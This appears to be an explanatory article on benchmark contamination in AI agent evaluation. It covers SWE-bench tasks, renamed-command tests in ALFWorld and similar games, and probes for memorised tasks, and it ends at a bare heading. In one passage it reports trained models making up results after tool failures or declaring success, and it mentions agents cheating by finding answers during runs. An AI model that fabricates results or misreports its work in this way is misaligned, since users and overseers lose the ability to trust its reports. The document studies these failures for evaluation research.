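# Benchmark contamination in AI agent evaluation: telling planning from memorised task formats

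## What an agent's benchmark score is meant to show, and how contamination distorts it

Benchmark contamination occurs when a model's training includes material that raises the model's score on a test without improving the ability the test is meant to measure. In ordinary question-and-answer tests, the model may have read the answers. Contamination is harder to identify in tests of AI agents, because the tasks take many steps and a successful run looks planned whether or not the agent planned it.

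An agent is a language model that acts in an environment over many steps. For example, it might open a file or run a command, then use the result to choose its next action. The model can only read and write text, so software called a scaffold carries out its actions and returns the results. The full record of one run, including its observations, reasoning, actions and outcome, is called a trajectory. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the record from the outcome using the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

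An agent benchmark is a collection of tasks, each with a starting environment and a way of deciding success. The main score reported is usually Pass@1, the share of tasks the agent solves when given one attempt at each. This score depends on both the model and the scaffold. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 scored between 2.7% and 28.3% on one set of coding tasks, depending on the scaffold. For this reason, SWE-bench runs a plainer track for comparing language models alongside its main leaderboard, which ranks whole systems.

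### One task, from issue to grade

SWE-bench is among the most widely used benchmarks for coding agents, and one of its tasks will serve as an example throughout. It comes from Django, a framework for building websites in Python, where someone filed an issue (a bug report or feature request) titled "ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None". The function checks a login name and password, but was querying the database even when it had no name to look up.

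The agent receives the issue text and the whole repository as it stood before the fix, and has to find the right place and edit the code. The human-written fix, known as the gold patch, adds two lines that make the function return immediately if the username or password is missing. The position of these lines matters because some sites identify people by another field, such as an email address, and for them the function first fills in the missing username from that field. The gold patch puts its check after this step. Placing the same two lines at the top of the function would stop the needless query, but would also reject every login that uses the other field.

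Two sets of tests that the agent can't see determine the grade. The fail-to-pass tests fail before the human fix and pass after it. For this issue, such a test has to call the function without a username and count the database queries. The pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, and they catch changes that break other parts of the program. The agent solves the task only if its code passes both sets.

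For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) filtered about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects down to 2,294 tasks of this kind. They kept a pull request if the project had accepted it, it resolved an issue and it changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after the change and dropped candidates without a fail-to-pass test. The average codebase has 438,000 lines, and the average gold patch adds or removes about 33. Claude 2, the best model at the time, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

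Some of the SWE-bench tasks were unfair. In one, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the issue reports that a parameter has no effect, but the hidden test passes only if the code issues a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the maintainers chose in a discussion the agent can't see. To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of them, with three developers per task, and rejected any task in which at least one developer found a serious flaw. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 that remained, and GPT-4o with the best scaffold scored 33.2% on it, compared with 16% on the original set. By early 2026 the best systems scored about 81%, and OpenAI stopped reporting the score, partly because it had found that models could reproduce some of the fixes from memory (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier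 coding capabilities*, 2026).

### Planning as behaviour that one can test

Computer scientists define a plan precisely. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) uses a formulation in which a planning problem consists of a domain (the facts that can hold and the actions available), an initial state and a goal. A plan is any sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state in which the goal is true. This definition doesn't depend on where the sequence came from, so an agent that writes the two Django lines from memory, in the right place, has produced a valid plan without doing any planning.

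Psychologists met the same difficulty with animals. A rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it expects the press to produce food, or out of habit. *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a review of this research, gives two criteria for goal-directed action: it reflects knowledge of the link between the action and its consequences, and the animal wants the outcome at the moment of choice. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a test for each. To test the first, experimenters start delivering the food whether or not the rat presses the lever, and see whether the rat presses less. To test the second, they let the rat eat its fill of one reward and see whether it keeps working for that reward. Habits are slow to respond to such changes. According to *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, a habitual system stores the average value of each action and cannot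 revise its choices until it has experienced the new consequences, whereas a planning system has a model of its environment and can adapt quickly.

For an agent, planning means choosing actions by working out their effects in the current task, so that its choices change correctly when the available actions, the state or the goal change. If the Django function filled in the missing username further down, or the maintainers wanted an error message instead of a silent return, a planning agent would write a different patch. An agent reproducing the old patch would leave it unchanged or change it incorrectly.

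*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) instead defines planning by what happens inside the model: its internal state must encode a later piece of its output in advance, and this must influence what it writes on the way there. By this test, Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, planned on some short coding tasks and improvised on others, and it sometimes planned towards a wrong answer. The behavioural definition suits an evaluator better because it requires no access to the model's internals. But the finding is a warning that a model can plan and still fail, or succeed without planning.

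A final pass or fail is therefore weak evidence about planning. The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) notes that SWE-bench and the web-browsing benchmark WebArena test planning only implicitly, through task completion. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) holds that a score supports a claim about a capability only when the evaluation keeps that capability necessary for success, so a pass supports a claim about planning only if the agent could not have passed without it. Similarly, researchers in animal cognition count success on a task as evidence of a skill after ruling out other ways the animal could have learned to do it, including earlier training and familiarity with the apparatus. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) recommends this practice for AI. A fail is no more informative than a pass, because an agent can plan well and still fail a test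 like the one from scikit-learn.

### What the model may have met in training

The simplest form of contamination is instance exposure, which means training on the test tasks or their solutions. It is hard to avoid for SWE-bench because the issues and their fixes are public on GitHub. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues checked for it by comparing models' performance on tasks from before and after the start of that year, and found little difference for most models. This was weak evidence against contamination, because every model in the comparison solved fewer than 5% of the tasks, which left little success to inflate.

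A semantic duplicate is a training item with the same content as a test item in different words. For example, one exercise in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the public training data of the model Olmo 3 contains a function that does the same job by another method. The researchers found at least one such duplicate for every MBPP exercise and for 76% of the problems in a set from the programming contest site CodeForces. Developers remove test items from training data with filters that mostly match strings of text, and no single filter caught more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

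Semantic duplicates in the training data also raise scores on tasks without duplicates. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the items in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on both halves. Accuracy on a related benchmark stayed flat, but the model scored close to chance there, so this is only weak evidence that the gain was confined to MuSR.

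Format exposure is training on tasks with the same interface (the action names, syntax and layout through which the agent works), step pattern or kind of solution as the test, even if no items are shared. The nearest published concept is "training on the test task", from Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They compared 56 language models and found that those trained after November 2023 beat older ones of equal training compute by 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and by 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The advantage disappeared when they gave every model the same extra training on tasks of the relevant kind, apparently because most of it had come from practice at the type of question.

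In an early example from SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues trained a model, SWE-Llama, on issues and fixes from 37 projects outside the benchmark. During training the model was always given exactly the files that the human fix had changed, so it learned to edit every file it was given. When the test also supplied exactly those files, the larger version solved 91 tasks, about 4%. When an ordinary search tool picked the files instead, many of them irrelevant, it solved 0.7%. Claude 2's score also fell, since the search often missed the right files, but less steeply, from 4.8% to 1.96%.

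Screening the training data for overlap does not solve this problem. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a thorough screen that checked 1,535 agent training tasks against 3,251 test items for exact, near and semantic matches. A training task could pass that screen and still share commands, layout and a typical sequence of steps with the test.

Whether exposure to a benchmark's task format counts as contamination depends on what the score is used to claim. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say that training on the test task is not malpractice, and a company that wants an agent to handle Django bug reports has good reason to want one that has practised on them. The problem arises when someone treats the same score as evidence that the agent can plan in settings it has not practised.

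Two other problems produce misleading scores even when the model has not seen the task in training. The first is a run-time leak, in which the agent finds the answer during the run, for instance by looking up a newer version of the code. Hamin and Edelman call this "solution contamination" in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The term can be confusing because the model may never have seen the task before. The second problem is faulty tests, which reject correct work or accept incorrect work.

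### A simple model of an inflated score

Suppose an agent solves a share r of the tasks by recall, and solves the rest at its true rate g. The observed score s is then

s = r + (1 − r)g

With r = 0.3 and g = 0.5, the score is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. An agent with no recall and a true rate of 0.65 gets the same score, so we cannot distinguish the two agents by score alone. A third agent with no recall and a true rate of 0.6 would rank below the first, although it is better at solving problems.

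The inflation, s − g, equals r(1 − g), so recall raises the scores of weak agents most. At r = 0.3, an agent with a true rate of 20% scores 44%, while one with a true rate of 90% scores 93%. If all the agents on a leaderboard had the same r, the gaps between their scores would be smaller than the gaps between their true rates by a fraction r.

The formula assumes that recall is unrelated to difficulty, so that the tasks the agent does not recall are a fair sample of the whole benchmark. Without that assumption, the same 65% score is compatible with very different true success rates, even if r stays at 0.3 and the success rate on the remaining tasks at 0.5. If the recalled tasks were easy and the agent would have solved 90% of them anyway, its true rate over the whole benchmark is 62%. If they were hard and it would have solved only 10%, the true rate is 38%. There is evidence for both patterns.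 Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates in the training data, while OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers had judged almost impossible.

The term r also differs from the share of tasks that appeared in the training data, because a model can see a task in training and retain nothing useful. *The Contamination Paradox* explains that leaked test data sometimes matters a great deal and sometimes hardly at all because memorisation depends on the size of the model and on how much memorising the test would reduce its training error. Format exposure affects g rather than r, since it raises the success rate on every task of the familiar form. An evaluator who removed every recalled task from the benchmark would therefore still overestimate how well the agent does elsewhere.

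These distinctions matter because companies and governments act on the scores. In 2024 OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several measures of how far its models could act on their own, as part of its framework for tracking catastrophic risks. If a new model scores higher because it has seen more of the test, the company may take precautions against an ability that has not grown, and customers may give the agent unfamiliar work that it cannot do. Faulty tests can instead lower scores and hide a dangerous ability. Outsiders are poorly placed to correct for these errors. *Position* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which calls on developers to disclose how far their training and test data overlap, found that most models have no public figures on this overlap. Third parties without access to the training data cannot measure it directly.

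## How familiarity with a task's format produces successful runs without planning

The simplest way to complete a multi-step task without planning is to replay a list of actions that worked before. This works only if every run starts in the same state and the same actions always have the same results. The Atari games that researchers long used to test game-playing programs met both conditions.

### Replaying moves in Atari games

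The Arcade Learning Environment is software that lets a program play games for the Atari 2600 console. Researchers used it to compare methods of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a reward such as the game score. The original version contained no randomness, a weakness that *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado and colleagues, 2017) exposed with a deliberately crude program called the Brute. The Brute records the move sequences it has tried and their scores, then plays the best one found so far, occasionally making a random move to look for a better one.

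The Brute averaged 6,909 points in the game Asterix, compared with 3,501 for DQN, a neural network that learns to choose its moves from the screen image. The Brute also won at Space Invaders, by 1,432 to 673, but lost the other three games in the comparison and barely scored in one of them. In an earlier test with a different procedure, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

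Machado and colleagues then introduced sticky actions, which gave the game a 25% chance at each step of repeating the previous move instead of carrying out the new one. The Brute's average score fell to 308 in Asterix and 148 in Space Invaders, while DQN's changed by at most 11% in any of the five games. One repeated move is enough to disrupt a fixed sequence, but a player that responds to the screen can correct for it. Varying only the start of the game, for example by making the program wait a random number of frames, is a weaker remedy because everything after the start remains predictable. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for research on such programs, adopted sticky actions as its default.

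Agents built on language models seldom meet exactly the same task twice, so memorising a fixed list of actions helps them little outside the test items they saw in training. A routine with blanks to fill in is more useful to memorise. Sticky actions, which randomly repeat an agent's previous action, are also a poor test for these agents. Repeating a joystick move does little harm, but repeating a purchase or a file deletion may change the task, so evaluators have to change something else.

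### A household task and its script

ALFWorld is a text game set in a house. The agent reads a description of a room, types a command and reads the result. Suppose the task is "heat the apple and put it in the fridge". A successful run might look like this:

1. go to countertop 1
2. take apple 1 from countertop 1
3. go to microwave 1
4. heat apple 1 with microwave 1
5. go to fridge 1
6. open fridge 1
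7. put apple 1 in/on fridge 1

An agent that has trained on many such runs may have learned the command names, their syntax and the usual order of steps, which is to find the object, take it, heat it and deliver it. It may also have learned what kind of solution the game rewards, and that every task is possible, the microwave always works, and the run ends once the object is in place. An agent that has memorised all this can fill in "apple" and "fridge" and succeed without working out what any command does.

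If the game renames "go to" as "navigate to" and lists the new command in its instructions, an agent that plans will use the new command from the first step. An agent following a memorised script will type "go to countertop 1", receive an error and may type it again.

Suppose instead that the apple is in a closed cabinet. A planner that finds the countertop empty searches other likely places, while an agent replaying the seven lines above fails at the second line. But recorded runs of this game include searches, because the agent can't see an object until it reaches the right place. An agent that follows a memorised routine could therefore have learned to check each location in turn until the object appears, and it would find the apple too. Moving the apple can reveal that an agent is replaying exact steps, but it can't show whether a successful agent is planning or following a flexible routine.

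Finally, suppose the microwave is broken. A planner looks for another way to heat the apple, such as a stove, and reports that the task is impossible if there is none. A script-follower keeps trying the microwave, or puts the cold apple in the fridge and declares success. This change is the most demanding because the correct response may never have earned a reward in training.

### Command names and syntax

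In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the renaming test in 16 environments from two agent benchmarks, AgentBench and AgentGym. Trajectory-SFT is supervised fine-tuning in which developers train a model to imitate a strong model's recorded runs on the tasks. The researchers tested several models that others had trained this way on AgentBench runs. They also trained four models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families on AgentGym runs, and tested each one before and after training.

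Each agent was tested with the original commands and with two sets of replacements, one made of synonyms, such as "press" for "click", and one made of meaningless codes, such as "z1" and "z2". The instructions still described what every command did, and software translated the new names back into the old ones, so the game itself did not change. If the agent used an old name, it received an error.

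Qwen3-8B, a small open model, performed very differently in SciWorld, a text game about science experiments, than in WebShop, a simulated online shop.

| Environment | Untrained: original names | Untrained: synonyms | Untrained: codes | Trained: original names | Trained: synonyms | Trained: codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 46.0 | 47.0 | 52.0 | 51.0 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| SciWorld | 60.1 | 55.3 | 50.8 | 86.2 | 67.1 | 59.5 |
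| WebShop | 10.8 | 13.3 | 14.6 | 86.4 | 80.4 | 84.7 |

On ALFWorld, training raised the score by 5 points under the original names but lowered it by about 10 under synonyms. An evaluator who tested only the original interface would have concluded that the agent had improved at household tasks. On SciWorld, training added 26 points under the original names and 12 under synonyms, so a little under half of the gain remained. On WebShop, nearly all of the gain remained under synonyms.

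WebShop also produced the largest drops among the older models. The three AgentLM models, made by training Llama 2 on AgentBench runs, all scored between 50 and 61 on AgentBench's version of WebShop with the original commands. They scored below 5 when the commands were replaced with either synonyms or meaningless codes. GPT-3.5 improved slightly with both replacements, so renaming the commands did not make the task harder in general. GPT-5-mini's score fell only from 36.2 to 34.2 with synonyms, but to 1.25 with codes. A drop with codes can therefore have causes other than training on recorded runs, so synonyms give a clearer test of that training's effect.

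In many of the failed runs, the agent behaved like the script-follower above. In one ALFWorld run, the agent typed "go to desk 1". The game replied that "go to" was invalid and that the agent should use "navigate to", but the agent then typed "go to drawer 1". Gu and colleagues counted such uses of old commands. In SciWorld with synonyms, Qwen3-8B went from almost none per task before training to 3.7 after it, and the smallest Gemma model went from 0.15 to 13. The main exception was a database environment, where some untrained models also kept using the old format. It was the standard way of marking a block of database code, so these models had probably seen it many times in ordinary training text.

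The researchers also measured how strongly an agent prefers the old names when both old and new ones work. They offered the two sets together, ran every task with each set listed first, and compared how often the agent used each. Their measure, Interface Reliance, is

IR = exp[ (1/K) Σ log( (n_old + 1) / (n_new + 1) ) ]

where K is the number of tasks, the sum runs over those tasks, and n_old and n_new are the number of times the agent used each kind of name in a task. A value of 1 means no preference. The logarithm keeps a few long runs from dominating. For example, suppose an agent uses an old name 20 times in one task and a new name once in another. The two ratios are 21 and 0.5. Their ordinary average is 10.75, but the formula gives about 3.2.

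On ALFWorld, the middle-sized AgentLM scored 15.5, while two models without the training scored 0.96 and 1.23. On WebShop, however, the same AgentLM scored 1.00, although it could hardly complete a purchase once the old names stopped working. A score near 1 therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent can cope without the old names, and an evaluator who can run only one of these tests should remove the old names.

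Gu and colleagues suggest that agents memorise command names when they must learn many commands from few examples. This would explain why renaming the commands hurt performance in SciWorld, which has 26, but made little difference in two environments with one and three. It doesn't explain the drop in AgentBench's WebShop, which has only two. Longer training doesn't reliably fix the problem. Over eight passes through the training data, performance under new names fell and then recovered in a database environment, but in SciWorld the gap between original and new names persisted to the end.

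Even smaller changes can have large effects. In *AgentRefine*, Fu, He and colleagues (2025) reworded ALFWorld's commands in four ways and adjusted the game to accept the new wording. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and three models trained from the base version of Llama 3. Two of these three were trained on recorded runs that included ALFWorld, one from the AgentGym data and the other from Agent-FLAN. The third, AgentRefine, had never trained on ALFWorld. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed.

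| Model | Original | "heat X with Y" becomes "heat X using Y" (also for cool and clean) | "go to" becomes "move to" | "take X from Y" becomes "from Y take X" | "apple 1" becomes "apple1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.4 | 23.1 | 24.6 | 17.9 | 17.9 |
| AgentGym data | 61.9 | 29.1 | 49.2 | 32.8 | 38.8 |
| Agent-FLAN data | 67.2 | 21.6 | 51.4 | 27.6 | 52.2 |
| AgentRefine | 44.8 | 50.0 | 51.5 | 54.5 | 45.5 |

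The Agent-FLAN model ranked first with the original wording, but changing one preposition in three commands reduced its successes by two thirds and put it slightly below the general-purpose Llama model. AgentRefine ranked first under three of the four changes. An evaluator's choice between these models would therefore depend on which set of results they saw.

Fu and colleagues also report average scores under "perturbation", but those averages include the original wording and a fifth condition that changes the training data rather than the wording. In that condition, they retrained the models without data from the test environments. For Agent-FLAN, they removed 672 of 34,440 training examples, and success on ALFWorld fell from 67.2% to 1.5%. Nearly all of the model's ability in this game therefore depended on about 2% of its training data, even though the rest included runs from other agent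 tasks.

GPT-4o generated AgentRefine's training data by inventing a wide variety of environments and tasks and playing through them, making and correcting mistakes. The researchers credit the corrections with making the model better at unfamiliar tasks, but the corrections don't explain why its scores stay stable when the wording changes. In a smaller experiment with 8,000 training examples, a version trained without corrections was just as stable, while halving the number of examples made the scores much more erratic. This suggests the stability comes from the amount of varied data, although the experiment did not vary the number of environments separately from the number of examples.

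All of these experiments used fairly small models, because researchers outside the large companies can train those and control what they learn from. They show that practice on a benchmark's interface can produce this dependence, but evaluators can't use them to determine how large the effect is in a leading commercial agent, whose training data is mostly secret.

### The order of steps and the kind of solution

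An agent that copes with new names may still depend on the usual order of steps. An early sign came from examples in the prompt rather than from training. In ReAct prompting, the model reads two worked examples, then writes out its reasoning between actions. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, tested this method on ALFWorld with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude Opus. The examples normally come from the same type of task as the test. When they came from another type, success fell sharply, even though the house and the commands were the same. Examples of moving one object did not reliably help with moving two.

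The written reasoning mattered less than its inventors had claimed. When Verma and colleagues replaced the reasoning in the examples with a stock phrase with no information about the task, GPT-4's success rate rose from 23.3% to 36.6%, and the two versions of GPT-3.5 changed by less than 4 points. Only Claude Opus did much worse, falling from 56.6% to 30%. Sensible reasoning in a trajectory is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning produced the actions. The same group published a revised version in a journal as *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025). These models are now far behind the best, so the finding is mainly a warning about what to check.

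More recently, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the training method makes a difference. Imitation rewards a model for producing the same commands as the recorded run. Reinforcement learning rewards it for reaching the right result, so one might expect the model to learn what the commands do. The researchers used each method to train a version of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the same kind of tasks, which involved looking up places and doing calculations with a set of software tools. Both versions became nearly perfect at the tasks in their familiar form. The researchers then changed the tools, the feedback and the order of steps.

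Reinforcement learning reduced errors when tool names were uninformative or misleading. In one test every tool had a random label, and in another a tool kept its familiar name but its description forbade its use. The imitation-trained model often called the wrong tool in these tests. The model trained by reinforcement learning did so less often and was also better at following feedback. When a tool returned an instruction to use another tool, the imitation-trained model tended to treat the reply as a success and continue its usual sequence, making up the missing result.

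Then the researchers reversed the order of two steps. In training, the agent had always used tool A to get information that tool B needed. In the new documentation, A needed information from B. Accuracy dropped steeply for both models, and both often proceeded as if the old order still held. The equivalent in the household task would be an agent that always heats the apple before opening the fridge, even in a house where the microwave is locked and the key is in the fridge.

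It is unclear why reinforcement learning helped with names more than with order, since neither changed during training. Lv and colleagues suggest that the penalty for failed calls pushes a model to read the tool descriptions, which would explain the result for names. But a model that reads the descriptions should also detect the new order, unless it reads them only to choose each tool and takes the sequence from memory.

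In some of this study's tasks, a necessary tool returned a fatal error and there was no alternative, so the correct response was to say that the task could not be done. Neither model did so often. The imitation-trained model answered as though nothing had gone wrong, while the other acknowledged that the tool had failed and then made up an answer. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the rewards, because every training task had an answer and the model was never rewarded for stopping. Imitation training seems to have made the problem worse. The model recognised 12.2% of these impossible tasks before training and 0.2% after 800 steps.

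To fix this, the researchers added altered runs to the imitation data, with renamed tools, unexpected replies and fatal errors. The refusal rate on impossible tasks rose to 99.6%, and the loss from reversing the order fell from 28 percentage points to about 10. The model had lost 8.5 points before any of this training, so the fix mostly undid damage that the imitation had caused.

A test for format exposure can itself become a familiar format, and the refusal rate is also an example of this. The altered training data included examples of stopping after a fatal error, and the test then checked whether the model stopped after one. The researchers generated the training changes without reference to the specific changes in the test, but the type of situation was the same. A model could therefore learn, as a routine, to stop when this kind of error appears. To test whether an agent recognises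 impossible tasks, an evaluator would have to make them impossible in a way the agent hasn't practised.

### Why a random split does not remove format exposure

Developers often guard against memorisation by splitting a benchmark at random, training on one part and testing on the other. This keeps the test answers out of the training data, but both parts still have the same format. Suppose a developer has 1,000 ALFWorld tasks, trains on 800 and tests on the other 200. The test tasks combine objects and places differently, but they use the same thirteen commands, follow the same few sequences of steps and can all be completed. An agent that has memorised the routines will do well on them.

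Spiesberger and colleagues measured this effect on ordinary question-and-answer tests in their experiments on semantic duplicates. They split each benchmark in half, trained Olmo 3 on copies or rewritten versions of one half, and tested it on both halves.

On MuSR, training on rewritten items raised accuracy about equally on both halves. Training on exact copies did the same, giving 87.9% on the copied half and 87.3% on the other. A common check for contamination compares scores on items that were in the training data with scores on items that were not. Here it would have shown almost no difference, although training on the benchmark had raised both scores by 20 points. In the simple model s = r + (1 − r)g, nearly all of the increase is in g, the success rate on items the model doesn't recall.

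Training on material about similar topics that did not duplicate any test item had little effect on MuSR performance, so the gain did not come from the subject matter alone. The data can't fully separate the remaining explanations. The model may have learned how MuSR constructs its stories, and it may also have learned a better way to reason about them, since its training examples included reasoning written by another model.

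The pattern varied between benchmarks. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, exact copies mostly produced recall, raising accuracy by 16.6 points on the copied half and 2.4 on the other. Rewritten versions gave a smaller but more even gain, of 8.7 points on one half and 7.2 on the other. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rewritten versions barely helped, and one rewriting method lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. Both results are harder to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on duplicates from both benchmarks.

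These experiments used far more test material than a developer is likely to include by accident. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore ran another using about four duplicates of each item per 10,000 training examples, an amount based on what they had found in Olmo 3's data. They trained three models on 10,000 examples each, replacing 500 of the examples with rewritten versions of items from half of MuSR. On the other half, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher than versions trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of that gap came from the clean version getting worse during training. The clean versions of the two Qwen models improved, so their gap came from the duplicates.

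If the gains reflected better reasoning in general, they should also appear on other benchmarks of the same kind. Mostly they didn't, though for MuSR the evidence is weak because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related benchmark. Training on ZebraLogic did not raise Olmo 3's score on a set of science questions, but that training had produced little gain on ZebraLogic itself. MBPP was the exception, as training on its rewritten exercises raised accuracy on HumanEval, another set of short Python exercises, from 55.3% to 67.0%. Gains from format exposure can evidently carry over from one set of small programming problems to another.

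None of these tests involved agents, so the 10-point figure can't be assumed to apply to them. But the reason a random split fails applies at least as strongly to agent tasks, which share commands and sequences of steps as well as a style of question. A held-out set can test generalisation only across features that differ from the training set. An evaluator has to hold out command names to find out whether an agent depends on them, and include test tasks that require a different order of steps to find out whether it depends on the order. The same reasoning applies to agents that work in code repositories with renamed functions and to models fine-tuned on formal planning problems.

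### When a learned routine counts as skill

A learned routine can be a useful ability even when it involves no planning. Much of what people call expertise consists of knowing what usually works. In WebShop, an online shopping task, training raised the share of purchases Qwen3-8B completed from about 11% to 86%. The share stayed above 80% when the commands changed, so the routine it learned evidently included a good deal about how to shop.

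Spiesberger and colleagues consider a broader version of the objection, that developers may no longer need models that cope with unfamiliar tasks because they can include every common task in training. They accept that this may be a reasonable way to build useful systems, but argue that developers who do this should say so, because people normally read a test score as a prediction about new cases. They add that even a model that does very well on tasks that fall between its training examples may not match one that can handle something new.

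As with other practice on a benchmark's format, whether a learned routine should count depends on what the score is used to claim. If a company wants an agent to process returns on its own website, and the website won't change, the test should use the same buttons. If the company updates its tools every few months, it needs to know how far the score falls when names change, since the worst agents above went from completing more than half of the tasks to almost none. The score on the familiar interface isn't good evidence of planning in unfamiliar settings in either case.

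When an agent fails after a renaming, the test supports the conclusion that its success depends on the names, but not that it can't plan at all. People who can plan still reach for the wrong light switch for weeks after moving house. By the definition used here, an agent that repeats a command after learning that it is invalid is not planning at that step, because its choice doesn't change when the available actions do. It might still plan well with commands it knows.

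The distinction between planning and memorisation matters less in assessments of dangerous abilities. An agent that has memorised a routine for breaking into a common type of computer network can do real damage to such networks, even if it could not work out an attack on an unfamiliar one. Evidence that the agent has seen the task format before casts doubt on whether its ability extends to other networks, but does not reduce the risk to familiar ones.

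## Check whether the model already knows the tasks

An evaluator can check for instance exposure by probing a model for knowledge it should not have, such as the text of a test task or its solution. These probes reveal little about format exposure, because an agent can memorise the routine of a household game without having seen the test tasks.

Which probe you can use depends on what you have access to. For most models, only the developer can search the training data. Anyone who can send prompts to a model can ask it to recall a task, and anyone who has the code a model wrote can compare it with the fix a human wrote.

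### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test items. Anthropic did this for CharXiv Reasoning, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers, and reported the result in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), which describes how the company tested the model. It picked questions with distinctive answers and searched all of its pretraining data for exact matches. Most of the question-and-answer pairs were still there as text, even though the company had already filtered out the benchmark's images.

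A match shows that the model had a chance to learn the item, but the model may have retained nothing. Anthropic therefore rewrote 100 CharXiv questions so that the answers changed, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Claude Mythos Preview and two competing models scored higher on the rewritten questions than on the originals, so Anthropic concluded that memorised answers had contributed little and kept CharXiv in its results. It also found many of the images from MMMU-Pro, another test that uses pictures, in its training data. It could not write equally difficult new versions of most of those questions, so it left the benchmark out of the card.

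A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model hasn't seen the tasks. Exact matching misses semantic duplicates like those Spiesberger and colleagues found in Olmo 3's data. A search for coding tasks must also cover much more than the benchmark's own files. Every later version of Django that keeps the two-line login fix contains the solution to that SWE-bench task, so a model can learn it from ordinary source code that never mentions the benchmark.

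### Canary strings

A canary string is a long random sequence of characters that benchmark creators put in each of their files. Because the sequence appears nowhere else, model developers can search a training corpus for it and remove the files that contain it. OpenAI recommends strict filtering of this kind, along with password protection for test data posted online.

An outsider can give the model the first part of the same string and ask for the rest. A model is very unlikely to complete a long random string by chance, so a correct answer shows that it trained on some page containing the string. That page may have been a discussion of the canary with none of the tasks on it. A wrong answer doesn't rule out that the model trained on the tasks, because it may have seen copies without the string, or seen the string too rarely to memorise it.

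Canary strings offer little protection for SWE-bench because its issues and fixes were in public repositories before the benchmark existed. A string added to the benchmark's files doesn't appear in those original copies.

### Asking the model to recall a task

A simple recall test is to give the model a task's ID, such as `django__django-11451`, and ask for the issue and the fix. OpenAI automated a more persistent version for its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, using GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task. OpenAI chose these models to exclude reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and acknowledges that the three probably differ in capability.

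GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, so it had the information it was trying to extract. It had 15 turns for each task and used the earlier turns to adjust its approach. In each turn it could change the instructions, the question or the prefill, which is the opening words that the tester writes for the model's reply and the model then continues. After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new detail about the task the reply contained and graded the contamination from none to strong.

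A questioner who knows the answer can easily give it away, so a second judge checked every case graded as strong to see whether GPT-5 had revealed too much. OpenAI staff then reviewed the strong examples the company published.

In the Django login example, GPT-5 gave GPT-5.2 the task's ID and most of the issue's title, then asked for the full sentence and the code change. GPT-5.2 named the right file and function and wrote both lines of the gold patch. The strongest sign that it had memorised the patch is the check for a missing password, because the hint mentioned only the username.

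OpenAI describes this reply as the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 wrongly put the two lines at the top of the function. There they would reject any login that passes the person's identifier under another name, such as `email`, instead of `username`. GPT-5.2 had evidently memorised the text of the fix but not all of its context. In an ordinary run it could read the file and might correct the position.

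Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a comment and four lines of code from a task in Astropy, an astronomy library. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the human fix deletes those lines. They were already in Astropy's source code, where the model could have learned them without seeing the solution. The example from Gemini 3 Flash is the best evidence of the three. Given only the ID, the model reproduced details of another Django issue and the corresponding code change, including the line numbers.

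OpenAI reports that all three models could reproduce the fix or specific details of the issue for some tasks, but it doesn't say how many. It also doesn't report testing the procedure on tasks too new for the models to have seen, which would show how often 15 turns of hints and guesses produce a false alarm. The closest thing to a control is SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark, where OpenAI found rarer and milder cases using the same procedure.

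A model may have memorised a task even if it fails to reproduce it when tested. It might reproduce the task only when given the surrounding code, or in response to a prompt that nobody tried. And a model that reproduces a fix on request might have solved the task without having memorised the fix.

### Passing tests that require outside knowledge

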